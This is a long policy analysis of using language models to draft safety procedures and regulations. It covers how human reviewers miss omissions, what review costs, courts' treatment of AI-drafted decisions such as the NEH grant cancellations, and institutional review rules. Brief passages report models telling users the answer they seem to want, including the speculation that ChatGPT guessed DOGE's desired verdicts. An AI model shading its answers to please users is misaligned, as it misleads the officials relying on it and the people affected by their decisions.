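*Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* used real hospital admission records. When a model gave physicians a biased answer, their answers often stayed the same or got worse, and showing them the model's reasoning did not help. The estimates are extremely uncertain, with a confidence interval for the odds that runs from 6 to more than 5,000, so they support the direction of the effect but not its size. They still give reason to doubt that a model's explanation of its own draft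 will keep a reviewer from being misled. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when they made the answer easy to verify.

People also defer more to automation as checking gets harder, according to research cited in *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*. Missing steps are hard to check for, so automation bias may be stronger for omissions than these experiments suggest.

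### Finding what a draft leaves out

The closest evidence on omissions comes from medicine, where models summarize consultations and hospital stays. The models appear to omit information more often than they invent it. *Knowledge Graph-Augmented Ambient AI for Clinical Note Generation* (2026) cites a review of nearly 13,000 machine-written sentences in which clinicians found an omission rate of 3.45% and an invention rate of 1.47%.

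Bedi, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, tested how well clinicians find such omissions. Three clinicians each compared 25 summaries with their sources, highlighted important source sentences that the summaries left out, and edited the summaries. For some of the summaries, software flagged likely omissions and inventions. Without the flags, the clinicians found 50.4% of the omissions on average, but their individual rates were 70%, 63% and 20%. If an organization relies on one reviewer, the share of omissions it catches therefore depends heavily on who that reviewer is.

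Without the flags, the clinicians removed or rewrote 47% of the invented sentences, so this small study does not confirm that omissions are harder to catch than visible errors. But the clinicians had the complete source and instructions to look for gaps, while a reviewer of the hatch procedure has no list of everything it should contain. The 25% in the hypothetical example is plausible for that reviewer, but nobody has measured it.

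Some of the missed omissions may also have been matters of opinion. The list of important sentences came from GPT-5, and only about 15% of the sentences the clinicians highlighted were on it. Experts also disagree with each other. In *OmitEHR* (2026), two clinicians judged the same 250 suggested omissions in 25 hospital summaries. Of these, 141 were accepted by at least one clinician, but only 71 by both. Experts should disagree less about a step that keeps a vessel from refilling, though perhaps not about how much background a procedure needs.

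Reviewers can also notice an omission without repairing it. In the study by Bedi and colleagues, clinicians who saw the flags highlighted 60.3% of the omissions, which was more than they highlighted without flags in the same amount of time, but the increase could be due to chance. The paper's headline figure of 79.0% also includes omissions that the software flagged and the clinician did not highlight. The flags did not make the finished summaries more complete, as editing reduced the share of omissions by about 12 percentage points with or without them. The three clinicians also co-wrote the paper.

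Review can still remove many mistakes. *For the record*, a literature review, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. A misheard word is on the page and often makes no sense in its sentence, so it is the kind of error reviewers handle best. *For the record* also warns that omissions may be particularly hard to identify.

Nobody appears to have run a comparable trial with lawyers checking drafted rules or engineers checking drafted procedures. Siddique calls for controlled studies of safety engineers to measure how they divide their effort and how many hazards they find independently.

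### Can saved drafting time pay for review?

In *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking*, Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, compares models to junior staff. He argues that an agency should not use a model's work if verifying it takes as much effort as doing it. A lawyer can check whether a draft rule is consistent with one court case by reading that case, but checking it against every relevant case would require researching them all.

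Ascher also wants agencies to generate no more text than their staff can review. He suggests an extra review by senior staff if a model's work affects the substance of a regulation. He thinks reviewers should also see the prompts, because models tend to give users the answer they seem to want. A reviewer who saw that a manager had asked for a hatch procedure with less downtime would know to read the exceptions closely.

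Supporters of using models to draft procedures can answer that plants can use the time saved on writing for review. Suppose an engineer needs ten hours to write a procedure and a colleague needs two to review it. If a model writes the draft in minutes, the plant could triple the review to six hours and still cut the total time by about half.

The answer holds only if the plant keeps those six hours and uses them well. An engineer learns that the feed line can refill the vessel by following the pipes, reading old incident reports and asking operators what goes wrong, which took some of the ten hours. Rereading the draft for six hours would not replace this work. Ascher quotes the law professor Bridget Dooling on the same point: "if you skip the writing, it's easy to skip the thinking."

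Measuring review by time alone can also make poor review look efficient. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) imagines two analysts who receive the same draft with two wrong figures. One checks it against the sources, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft, leaves the errors in and finishes in six minutes. The second analyst appears to save 28 minutes more than the first, but someone will have to deal with the wrong figures later.

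Lijo calculates when checking is worth the time. Let κ be the average number of minutes it takes to find an error, R the minutes to repair it and c the minutes it costs if it escapes. Checking pays when the chance that a draft contains an error is above

> κ / (c − R)

If an error takes 5 minutes to find, 10 to repair and 600 to deal with later, review takes more time than it saves when the error rate is below about 0.85%. To be 95% confident that a model's error rate is below that threshold, someone would have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors. In a safety procedure, a missed error could easily be a hundred times worse. The threshold would then be about 0.008%, and the audit would need about 36,000 drafts without an error, far more than any plant writes.

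The formula assumes that a draft has at most one error that matters and that a reviewer who keeps looking will eventually find it. The second assumption may not hold for omissions, because a reviewer who doesn't know about the feed line could reread the procedure many times without noticing that it is missing. The formula may therefore understate how much checking a safety document needs, and it is of little use in deciding what kind of checking to do.

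Measured time savings shrink when review is included. OpenAI announced that models could complete the professional tasks in GDPval, its test of realistic office work, about 100 times faster than experts. Lijo notes that the speedup with GPT-5 was between 1.12 and 1.39 times when an expert reviewed each output and redid the failures. Review time alone would limit the speedup to 3.6 times even if every output were perfect. GPT-5 dates from 2025, and a better model would get closer to that limit, but only faster or less thorough review could raise it.

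Some hospitals use models to draft replies to patients' messages, which provides evidence from daily work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts and that measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt less burdened. TechTarget's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* reports that one study at New York University found a saving of 7%, or about 20 seconds per reply. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) describes an analysis of 146,000 conversations, which found that physicians may spend longer editing a draft than they would need to write the reply. Using a model could save more time on a long regulation, which takes longer to write than a short reply, but reviewers would also have far more to check.

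The hospitals had no limit on volume like Ascher's. In *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025), 75 health professionals used only 19.4% of the drafts. The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, and the drafts for those messages gave staff more to read.

Software can reduce that load by selecting what people read. *A Multi-Pass Large Language Model Framework* (2025) describes a system that checks radiology reports for errors. When the researchers added steps to extract the relevant text and remove false alarms, the number of reports that needed human review fell from 192 to 88 per 1,000, and the system caught errors about as well as before. This leaves reviewers more time for each flagged report, but they won't see errors in reports that the software doesn't flag.

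Applied strictly, Ascher's rule would forbid most drafting of safety documents, because finding every missing hazard takes about as much work as a full hazard analysis. But checking takes less work if engineers have already finished a hazard analysis, because a reviewer can go through it and see whether the drafted procedure covers each constraint. Without one, somebody has to do the analysis, and drafting with a model saves much less work.

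Ascher is unsure whether summaries of public comments pass his test, because fully checking one would mean reading all the comments. He suggests that agencies use a model to summarize the comments on past rules and compare the results with their own earlier analyses. This would show how often the model misses an important comment, but it wouldn't identify the comments it missed on a new rule.

### Which remedies have evidence behind them?

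Of the ways to help reviewers catch mistakes, having them list the hazards independently before reading the draft has the best support, though none of the evidence comes from safety engineering. They can then compare the draft with their own list. *Trusting the Tool* cites research in which people relied less on an AI's wrong recommendations if they had to make their own decision before seeing them. In *First Impressions* (2026), which tested consumers' attitudes to products, AI summaries swayed people more when they read the summary before other users' reviews than after them.

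An experiment on machine reviewers helps explain why a list might work. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, gave models pairs of clinical notes in which one note had a fault. The models scored the faulty note lower in 79% to 94% of pairs when the fault was an added or altered statement, but in only 50% to 63% when it was an omission. Guessing would give 50%. Rewording the question or taking a vote did not make the models useful, but they improved when they first listed the facts from the consultation and then checked the note for each one. Even the version that caught the most omissions flagged only 36.9% of the notes that had them, and it wrongly flagged 6.2% of the sound notes.

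A checklist replaces the open question "is anything missing?" with specific questions that have definite answers. But it can include only what its writer knows, and at Moerdijk nobody knew about the dangerous reaction.

A checklist helps in the same way when an organization already knows what a document must contain. Purolea would have learned about process validation from a one-page list of the drug manufacturing rules. Fox and colleagues found that about a third of the models' improvement came from having the list, and the rest came from giving a separate verdict on each fact. If the same is true of people, reviewers should answer each item separately instead of signing once at the end. After each section, Tetteh and colleagues' hazard analysis tool prompts the engineer to add, remove or expand items and to name hazards the tool may have missed. It is unknown whether engineers find more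 hazards with these prompts.

Planting errors is a good way to measure how well reviewers catch mistakes. *RadMatch* (2026) put errors into radiology reports and had radiologists read them without knowing how many there were. The radiologists recorded an average of 0.1 errors in reports with none planted, 1.3 in those with one or two, 2.7 in those with three or four, and 4.2 in those with five to seven. An industrial plant could test its own reviewers the same way to find out whether they catch closer to 25% or 70% of omissions. The study does not show that such tests make reviewers more careful.

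Planting an omission is harder than planting an error. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a clinical note, only 71 of 126 attempts passed their checks. Most of the others failed because the fact survived elsewhere in the note or the note no longer read naturally. Someone who deletes the isolation step from the hatch procedure would also have to check the introduction and the diagram for mentions of it, and then make sure the damaged version never reached the operators.

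Of these remedies, only trials with the people who will use a procedure compare the text with the work as it is actually done, but they also have the least experimental evidence for machine-written text. Operators in the study by Ashraf and colleagues gave reasons for departing from the written steps that a desk reviewer would probably not have guessed. A trial can also expose a fault that careful reading misses. The Kingsland water superintendent read the ordinance before the vote and missed the yearly fee, which he might have spotted if he had made out a sample bill.

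A trial tests only the conditions that occur during it. If a crew tries out the hatch procedure while the feed pump is off, the vessel will stay empty and the missing isolation step will do no harm. To reveal the missing step, someone has to run the trial with the feed line under pressure, on a rig where nobody can get hurt, and they will think of that only if they have already identified the refilling hazard.

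## Who is legally responsible for a rule that a model drafted?

The agency that issues a rule, or the company that adopts it, is responsible for its contents, regardless of who or what wrote it. Nobody can sue or fine a language model. Two attempts to blame AI have failed, one by the government's lawyers, who tried to blame ChatGPT in a federal court in New York, and one by Purolea, which blamed its AI agent during a drug inspection. It is much less clear how anyone can hold an agency responsible for a model's draft if the agency never reveals that a model wrote it.

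### What a regulation has to survive in court

Under the Administrative Procedure Act (APA), US agencies normally propose a rule, take public comments and then issue a final rule. The agency must explain its reasons and answer the significant comments when it issues the final rule. People harmed by the rule can ask a court to strike it down. The court can consider whether Congress gave the agency the power to issue the rule and whether the rule violates the Constitution. It must also set aside a rule that is "arbitrary" or "capricious".

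The Supreme Court explained the "arbitrary and capricious" test for agency rules in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A rule fails if the agency relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider, entirely ignored an important aspect of the problem, or gave an explanation that contradicts the evidence or is too implausible to be a matter of expert judgment.

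In that case, the Department of Transportation had repealed a requirement that cars have airbags or automatic seat belts, partly because manufacturers planned to fit belts that people could easily detach. The Court found that the department had never considered requiring airbags alone. The test therefore applies to repeals as well as new rules, and an agency that deletes a regulation on the advice of a tool like DOGE's SweetREX must justify doing so. Ascher writes that this kind of review is deferential in theory but often rigorous in practice, because courts look closely for factual and logical errors.

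Suppose a federal agency uses a model to draft a national rule on opening pressurized vessels. The draft could fail in several ways, but a challenger could find only some of them from the published documents.

| Fault | Why a court could object | Can a challenger find it in the published documents? |
|---|---|---|
| The preamble wrongly claims that a vented vessel cannot refill | The explanation contradicts the evidence | Yes, by checking the evidence |
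| A model's summary drops a worker's comment about refilling, and the agency never answers it | The agency ignored an important aspect of the problem | Yes, by comparing the comments with the replies |
| The preamble gives a plausible reason that no official held | The stated reason is not the real one | Only with internal records |
| No official considered whether the model's pressure limit was right | The agency may not have made the decision itself | Only with internal records |

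A court can strike down a rule over a false premise or an unanswered comment, whether a person or a model made the mistake, so a challenger does not need to know who wrote the draft. But courts often refuse to consider an objection that nobody raised during the comment period. If no commenter mentions the feed line, a rule that overlooks it could survive a lawsuit.

Courts judge an agency by the reasons it gave when it acted and reject reasons that its lawyers supply later. Once officials have settled on a rule, a model can write the preamble in minutes, before the rule is published. Its reasons would not count as late, but they could still be false. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court rejected the government's explanation for adding a citizenship question to the census as contrived, and said that agencies must give "genuine justifications for important decisions".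 The challengers in that case had internal documents that cast doubt on the official reason.

The remaining possibility is that officials approve a draft without thinking about it. Ascher argues that an agency that only proofreads a model's output fails in its legal duty to consider the relevant factors and the public's comments. He calls this kind of argument reasonable but untested. Older decisions about the computer models that agencies use for forecasts and other technical analysis give it some support. Courts required agencies to defend those models in full and insisted that responsibility for the policy "remains with the agency rather than the computer."

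A language model is harder to defend in that way. In the Bloomberg report excerpted by SEJ, former federal officials warn that courts may overturn actions associated with AI. Hans van Oostrom, who directs an AI centre at the University of Florida, says it is generally impossible to understand how most current AI systems reach their conclusions. This limitation matters more for sorting comments than for drafting. An official can check the reasoning in a drafted paragraph and adopt it without knowing how the model produced it, but if a model labels 50,000 comments as supportive or opposed, the agency relies on judgments it cannot fully explain.

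### The humanities grants

The most relevant court decision so far concerns cancelled grants, not a regulation. In *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*, McMahon (2026) ruled on the April 2025 termination of more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. The endowment is a federal agency that funds work in fields such as history, literature and philosophy.

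President Trump had ordered agencies to end grants connected with diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI). The endowment's staff rated its grants for their connection to DEI, and two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over the review. Neither had worked in government or managed grants before joining the administration.

To find more grants to cancel among those the staff had not connected with DEI, Fox gave ChatGPT the short description of each one and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" ChatGPT had to answer yes or no and explain why, in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted that he was unsure how ChatGPT understood the term. He and Cavanaugh did not read the grant applications.

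The words "at all" in the question made it easy for ChatGPT to answer yes. It linked DEI to a whaling museum's plan to display a whale skeleton, the restoration of a Dutch colonial house in Albany, and the preservation of old Boston Pops broadcasts. In hundreds of other cases, its only reason was that a project concerned a particular race, gender or other protected trait. McMahon speculates that ChatGPT may have inferred what answer the DOGE employees wanted, but the wording of the question could explain much of the result.

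Fox put ChatGPT's explanations into the spreadsheets as "DEI rationales" and gave them to Michael McDonald, the endowment's acting chairman, who did not know that ChatGPT had written them. McDonald asked DOGE to spare the grants whose rationale showed no connection with DEI, but he added that "it's your decision", and Fox and Cavanaugh refused. DOGE then sent termination letters with McDonald's typed signature. The letters claimed, among other things, that the grants failed to comply with their terms, although nobody had examined each recipient's compliance.

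The government argued in court that if anyone had classified the grants by viewpoint, it was ChatGPT. McMahon rejected this because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question, set the criterion and adopted the answers. Fox called the answers an "intermediary step", but neither he nor the government identified any grant that he had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. McMahon called ChatGPT "the Government's chosen instrument" and compared the government's argument to a lawyer blaming AI for invented citations in a brief.

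The same reasoning should apply to regulations. An agency that publishes a pressure limit would be unlikely to escape responsibility by telling a court that a model chose it. But the decision does not establish how carefully an official has to review a model's draft. McMahon ruled that the terminations violated freedom of speech and equal protection and that DOGE had no authority to make them. The plaintiffs did not seek a ruling under the APA at that stage, so she did not decide whether the use of ChatGPT was arbitrary. Even if Fox had checked every answer, the terminations would still have been unlawful, because the criterion was unconstitutional and DOGE had no power to apply it.

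In *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI*, Ascher (2026) takes the decision to mean that models are tools and that officials are responsible for how they use them. He overstates ChatGPT's role when he writes that DOGE adopted its outputs as the basis for more than 1,400 terminations. McMahon found that DOGE terminated 1,057 grants because it considered them related to DEI, and that it also targeted grants because they dated from the Biden administration. Ascher is more persuasive about the prompts as evidence, since officials rarely write down an unlawful motive, and Fox's question and ChatGPT's answers recorded one for hundreds of grants.

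McMahon permanently barred the government from enforcing the terminations. The endowment has begun to restore the grants, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The American Council of Learned Societies is pursuing its own appeal over closed offices and programs, separate from the grant dispute. McMahon is a trial judge, so her decision does not bind other courts.

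### How would a challenger find out?

The plaintiffs were able to obtain Fox's prompts and use them as evidence. The administrative law professor Bridget Dooling argues in the abstract on Legal Theory Blog that people who want to challenge a regulation usually lack this kind of evidence. They can object that an agency misused AI only if they know that a model helped write the regulation, and they may not be able to tell from the text if the agency does not disclose it.

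Dooling argues that the "presumption of regularity" reinforces the secrecy. Under this doctrine, courts assume that officials have done their jobs properly unless there is clear evidence otherwise. Courts normally review a regulation using the administrative record, which the agency itself assembles from the documents it considered. A challenger who suspects that officials approved a model's draft without reading it needs internal documents to prove it, but a court is unlikely to order the agency to produce them unless the challenger already has some proof.

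In the humanities case, for example, the government first produced an administrative record of 27 documents, none of which mentioned generative AI. McMahon ordered it to produce more, and it handed over about 3,700 further documents, which revealed the use of ChatGPT. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *American Council of Learned Societies v. McDonald* describes months of disputes over these records, including an allegation that the government had refused to search DOGE's files at all. McDonald testified that he had set messages on Signal, a private messaging app, to delete automatically after a few days.

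Dooling's argument may still hold for regulations, even though the plaintiffs eventually got the evidence. McMahon ordered the government to produce more because the first record did not explain how anyone had chosen the grants. A regulation with a long preamble would at least appear to have an explanation, even if a model had invented it. A court would then have less reason to demand internal documents, so a well-written draft could be better protected from scrutiny than a bad one.

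Challengers have other ways to learn about AI use. Journalists obtained internal records about the Department of Transportation's plan to draft rules with Gemini, and Ascher suggests that people commenting on the department's proposals ask whether it used AI. Challengers can also look for false premises and unanswered comments without knowing who wrote the text. The problem Dooling describes is most serious when a regulation looks well reasoned but no official made the important choices.

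### Does it matter who wrote the words?

Defenders of drafting with models can point out that officials have always signed text that others wrote. Junior staff draft most documents in large organizations, contractors write parts of regulations, and lobbyists supply wording that agencies sometimes adopt. A senior official may never read all of a 500-page rule. On this view, courts should ask whether the official had the authority to issue the rule and whether the published reasons support it, regardless of who wrote the first draft.

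A good deal of law supports this argument. Courts applying the *State Farm* test review the agency's reasoning, not its choice of drafter, so whether a pressure limit is arbitrary does not depend on whether a model or an experienced engineer proposed it. Requiring an official to write every sentence would also rule out most of the help that agencies have relied on for decades.

Dooling accepts part of the argument, that AI and other outside helpers can legitimately assist with rulemaking, but she considers policy decisions "human terrain". In her view, contractors had already weakened the assumption that agencies control the writing of their rules, and AI undermines it completely. Existing practice doesn't settle the matter for her, because she considers some of it a problem too.

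A contractor or a junior lawyer can also explain a choice afterwards. If an official asks why the draft allows a tenth of a bar of pressure, the engineer who chose the figure can point to a calculation or admit that it was a guess. A model can give a reason when asked, but it may not be the reason the model chose the figure. Nobody could trace a reason for Kingsland's 500-foot distance for small houses even a few months later. An agency can avoid this problem by having an official work out the reason before the agency adopts the figure, but this takes time that a 20-minute draft is supposed to save.

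The two sides mainly disagree about what counts as a decision. In *United States Telecom Association v. FCC* (2004), a US federal appeals court held that an agency may ask outsiders for advice but generally may not delegate its decisions to them unless Congress allows it. An official who considers three pressure limits suggested by a model and picks one has taken advice. If the official signs the draft without noticing that it contains a limit, it is hard to identify anyone who chose that limit. McMahon faced a similar problem, because McDonald's name was on the letters but DOGE had made the choices, though in her case two people had still made the decision.

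### Laws that a legislature passes

Courts review laws passed by elected bodies differently from agency rules. They can strike down a law that violates a constitution or was passed without the required procedure, but they do not usually require the legislature to give a reasoned answer to every objection. A legislature makes a draft into law by voting for it, so ChatGPT's authorship of Kingsland's data center ordinance was not itself a legal defect. The ordinance was open to challenge because the city had not held a public hearing.

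In 2023, the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed a law on replacing stolen water meters. After it took effect, Ramiro Rosário, the councillor who had proposed it, revealed that ChatGPT had written the text. The council's president at first called this a dangerous precedent. But the councillors had voted for the wording, and any of them could have objected to it.

The UK Parliament leaves ministers to set much of the detail of safety law in regulations. English law has no general requirement that they justify those regulations at the length US courts expect from an agency. But a public body that consults on a proposal must do so fairly. In *R (Moseley) v Haringey* (2014), the UK Supreme Court confirmed that this includes conscientiously considering the responses before deciding.

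A minister who read only a model's summary of the responses might fail that test, especially if the summary left out the warning about the feed line. English courts already allow ministers to rely on summaries by civil servants, so a challenger would probably have to show that the summary omitted something important. As in the United States, the challenger could compare the published responses with the government's reply, but would struggle to show how the minister reached the decision.

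### Employers and manufacturers

Companies cannot pass their safety duties to a model. In *FDA's Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance*, the law firm Morgan Lewis concludes from the FDA's letter to Purolea that manufacturers remain fully responsible for AI-generated work, including its omissions. Earlier FDA warning letters about AI concerned whether an AI product was itself a medical device, not how a company used AI to comply with the rules. A warning letter states the agency's position and is not a court ruling, but this position follows from manufacturers' ordinary duty to have procedures that meet the regulations.

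Some safety rules also limit how much of the work a company can leave to a model. The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process safety management standard, which covers plants with large quantities of certain hazardous chemicals, requires a team to carry out the hazard analysis. The team must include people with expertise in engineering and operations, and at least one employee who knows the process being analyzed. The employer must also certify every year that the operating procedures are current and accurate.

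If the plant with the reactor hatch came under this standard, its engineers could use a model to suggest hazards or draft the steps, but not to replace the team. An employer that certified a procedure without the isolation step would be responsible for the false certification, even if a model had dropped the step during a rewrite.

In Britain, the Management of Health and Safety at Work Regulations 1999 require every employer to make a "suitable and sufficient" assessment of the risks from its work and to appoint competent people to help it comply. The Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, publishes example risk assessments, but it warns employers that copying one and adding the company's name does not satisfy the law, because they have to think about the hazards in their own business.

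That warning applies equally to a risk assessment that a model writes from a one-line request. The assessment may be well organized and mention all the usual hazards of pressurized vessels, but it cannot cover a feed line that the employer never described. The employer can still start from the draft, since the regulations do not require a person to write the first version. If someone who knows the site walks through the job, corrects the draft and adds what is missing, the result may be better than what a small firm would have written alone.

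Depending on the contract, a company might recover some of its losses from the firm that sold it the drafting tool, much as the Australian government got part of its fee back from Deloitte. But as the employer, the company would still have to answer to the safety regulator and to any worker injured by following the procedure.

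## What review practices have organizations adopted?

An organization is responsible for whatever it issues, so most rules on AI drafting require a person to check the output. The rules differ on who does the checking, what they compare the draft with and what record they leave. These details determine which faults a review can find.

### What each kind of check can find

A plant could check a model's rewrite of a hatch procedure in four ways. In a source check, someone looks up each citation and compares the cited passage with the claim. In a version comparison, software lists every difference between the draft and the last approved text. In a hazard check, an engineer looks for a step in the draft that deals with each hazard in the hazard analysis. In a user trial, a crew follows the draft on the equipment or a test rig.

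| Fault in the draft | Source check | Version comparison | Hazard check | User trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It cites a standard that does not exist | Finds it | Shows that the citation is new | Misses it | Misses it |
| "Must" has become "should" | Misses it | Finds it | May find it | Probably misses it |
| The rewrite dropped the isolation step | Misses it | Finds it | Finds it if the analysis lists refilling | Finds it only with the feed line under pressure |
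| The approved text never had the isolation step | Misses it | Misses it | Finds it if the analysis lists refilling | Finds it only with the feed line under pressure |
| Nobody can see the gauge from the hatch | Misses it | Misses it | May find it | Finds it |

Comparing a draft with the approved version can't reveal errors in the approved version. If a model had copied the Moerdijk start-up instructions perfectly, the comparison would have shown no differences, and the plant would still have exploded. A source check can't find a missing step either.

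### Drug factories: approval by a separate unit

The US rules for drug manufacturing date from 1978 and don't mention AI. The current text in the eCFR, the online edition of federal regulations, requires a firm's quality unit to approve or reject every procedure or specification that affects a drug's identity, strength, quality or purity. Another provision, *Written procedures; deviations* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2019), requires the departments concerned to draft, review and approve production procedures before the quality unit reviews and approves them. Changes need the same approvals, so an employee who has a model shorten an approved procedure can't use the new version until it has them.

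These rules name an approver and keep the approver separate from the drafter, but they do not specify what the quality unit should compare a draft with. A quality unit can also fail, as Purolea's did. The FDA responded to that failure by insisting on the existing duty and did not write a new one for AI.

Pharmaceutical Technology's *What FDA's AI Warning Letter Tells Us About GMP Accountability* (2026) recommends more specific steps. A firm first decides which drafting tasks to permit. Before the model writes anything, staff collect the approved sources, such as the current procedure, the product specification and the validation report. A subject expert checks the draft against those sources and the process at the site, the quality unit approves it, and the firm keeps the evidence. One author runs the company GxPilot and the other works on quality at the drug maker Takeda, so this is industry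 advice, not a legal requirement.

Collecting the sources first might have helped Purolea. Someone looking for the validation report would have found none and might have asked why. The reviewer could also see which sentences had no source. But the method depends on somebody knowing that the folder should contain a validation report.

The article recommends that firms keep the sources, the reviewer's main checks, the changes made before approval, the approval and the version history, but not necessarily every prompt. Those records would be enough to defend the final document in an inspection, but they might not show why the document's priorities shifted, because the request that caused the shift, such as "make this less of a burden during restarts", could be in a discarded prompt.

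ISPE (2025), an association for pharmaceutical engineering, sells a 290-page guide to AI for $500 to members and $975 to others. A large manufacturer can easily afford it, but a small firm that uses an AI agent in place of a compliance expert is less likely to buy it.

### Europe's draft rule for drug makers

The European Union is writing a rule specifically about AI. The European Commission's *Stakeholders' Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, now closed, asked for comments on a new annex on AI and on revised rules for documentation and computer systems. *Annex 22*, published by PIC/S, a body through which national drug inspectorates coordinate their work, contains the July 2025 draft of the AI annex.

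The draft would keep language models out of critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. It would accept only models that no longer learn and always give the same output for the same input. In other uses, qualified staff would always be responsible for making sure a language model's output suits its purpose.

It is unclear which side of that line a drafted procedure falls on. A wrong mixing time can ruin a batch, which suggests that drafting is critical, but people approve the text before anyone uses it, so the model's effect is arguably indirect. The objection to varying output is also weaker here. A model may write a different procedure each time, but the text stays the same once the quality unit has approved it.

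Two of the draft's provisions would be useful for model-written documents, although firms would only have to consider applying them to language models. Under the first, a firm that relies on a person's check instead of thoroughly testing the model should monitor that person's training and performance, as it would for any other manual task. Few other rules call for measuring the reviewer's performance. Under the second, a model should perform at least as well as the process it replaces, so a firm would need to count the faults in procedures its own staff had written, which hardly anyone has done.

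The ban on language models is still only a proposal and may be dropped. The European Medicines Agency's (EMA) *Final Minutes* (2026) give early 2027 as the planned publication date. At a meeting in February 2026, industry representatives asked regulators to allow language models in critical uses under a strong risk-based framework (EMA, 2026). At a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026, EMA asked experts how reliably guardrails, meaning technical limits and checks around a model, can catch invented data and wrong recommendations. It also asked whether some decisions are so critical that no combination of guardrails and human oversight would be enough (EMA, *Good manufacturing practice*).

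### National governments: rules for uses, not documents

In the United States, the White House budget office's memorandum M-25-21 of April 2025 sets stricter duties for federal agencies when their use of AI is "high-impact". This means that the AI's output is a principal basis for a decision with a legal, binding or otherwise significant effect on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, assess its effects, train the people who operate it, and monitor it once it is in use.

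A regulation on pressurized vessels clearly has such an effect. But an agency can argue that its officials decided what the rule should be and the model only wrote it down, much as the Environmental Protection Agency argued about its summaries of public comments. If the argument succeeds, the memorandum's strictest duties do not apply to the draft. Even if it fails, the duties concern the AI system, so an agency could test Gemini thoroughly and publish the use in its inventory without checking whether a particular rule had dropped an exception.

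The UK government's *AI Playbook* (February 2025) gives civil servants ten principles for using AI, including keeping meaningful human control at the right stages and being open about its use. A department could follow these two in many ways, and the principles don't cover what a reviewer should compare a drafted regulation with.

### San José and San Francisco

City guidelines give individual employees more practical instructions. The City of San José's *Generative AI Guidelines* (last updated April 2025) require staff to check AI output against several sources. Staff must cite a credible source, such as an official city document, for any statement of fact, and they must find that source themselves because models can invent sources. The city also expects anyone writing a memo about a policy change to do the research behind it, so the writer still does some of the thinking that a quick draft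 would let them skip.

The City of San José has narrowed its rule on when staff must disclose AI use. Its *San Jose Generative AI Guidelines* (2023) required staff to cite AI when a "substantial portion" of the final text came from it, and left that phrase to be defined later. Under the 2025 version, staff cite AI if it wrote the entire text or if the text sounds more like AI than like the city. Text that someone has edited typically does not need a label.

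This makes the label depend on style. If an employee changes the tone of an AI-drafted hatch procedure but leaves in its most dangerous number, a pressure limit that the model made up, the procedure probably needs no label because it no longer sounds like AI. The rule for pictures is stricter, since they must carry a label even after substantial editing.

San José's one-minute form on AI use would not help much in tracing such a draft, because staff fill it in anonymously and only once for each type of use. The chats would be more useful. Staff must use a work account, and public records rules cover the conversations they keep, so a journalist could request them, as Sanford did in Washington State.

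The city's risk levels also fit safety procedures poorly. The guidelines class internal documentation, such as an instruction manual for staff, as low-risk because it takes many more steps to affect the public. Uses that can alter people's rights, freedoms or access to services are high-risk, and several people should review them, but the guidelines don't include physical injury to a worker among these effects. A manager at a city water plant could therefore treat a model-drafted procedure for entering a tank as low-risk, even though an error in it could kill someone.

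The City of San José's AI handbook adds a formal AI Review for new technology purchases and data projects that involve AI. An employee who drafts a rule in a ChatGPT account the city already pays for would probably not trigger this review.

The City of San Francisco's *San Francisco Generative AI Guidelines* (July 7, 2025) cover contractors, consultants and vendors as well as employees. This matters because an outside firm can bring AI-written text into a government document, as Deloitte did in Australia. The city tells staff to disclose AI use in public-facing or sensitive work. Because the rule depends on the type of document rather than how the text sounds, it would cover an edited draft that San José would probably exempt. Staff must also record AI tools in a city inventory, which does not list the documents written with them.

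### Small cities and counties

In September 2026, the board of aldermen in Centralia, a small city in Missouri, unanimously passed an ordinance on staff use of AI, according to KBIA's public radio report *'An extra layer of protection'*. Staff must be able to verify the accuracy of anything AI generates. Supervisors decide how far each department may use AI, and employees who exceed those limits can be disciplined or dismissed. AI-generated images, video and audio need a supervisor's written permission. KBIA mentions no such requirement for text.

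Checking accuracy works well for the city's Facebook posts, one of the uses its administrator described. It works less well for binding rules, because much of a rule consists of commands. A command such as "Only the shift supervisor may authorize an exception" can't be checked for accuracy the way a population figure can. A reviewer has to ask whether the city meant to give the supervisor that power.

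Fulton County, Georgia, had no rules on using AI to draft legislation when commissioners began arguing about it. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Should officials use AI to write laws?* reports that Commissioner Dana Barrett, citing an AI detection tool, accused colleagues of using AI to write four resolutions that would change the county's rules on public comment and ethics. Marvin Arrington Jr., who had introduced three of the resolutions, neither confirmed nor denied using AI and compared it to the staff, templates and search engines that officials already use. The commission tabled the resolutions or did not vote on them.

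Detection tools are weak evidence, and San José's guidelines warn that they have led instructors to accuse students falsely. Even a correct result would not have shown whether a resolution is sound. Both commissioners now want rules. Barrett proposes a committee stage in which people debate and edit AI-drafted text, while Arrington has sent county staff his own draft policy. Commissioner Ellis, who wrote the fourth resolution, pointed out that the County Attorney's office reviews all their work. That review could catch a conflict with state law, but a lawyer might have no reason to question a technical limit.

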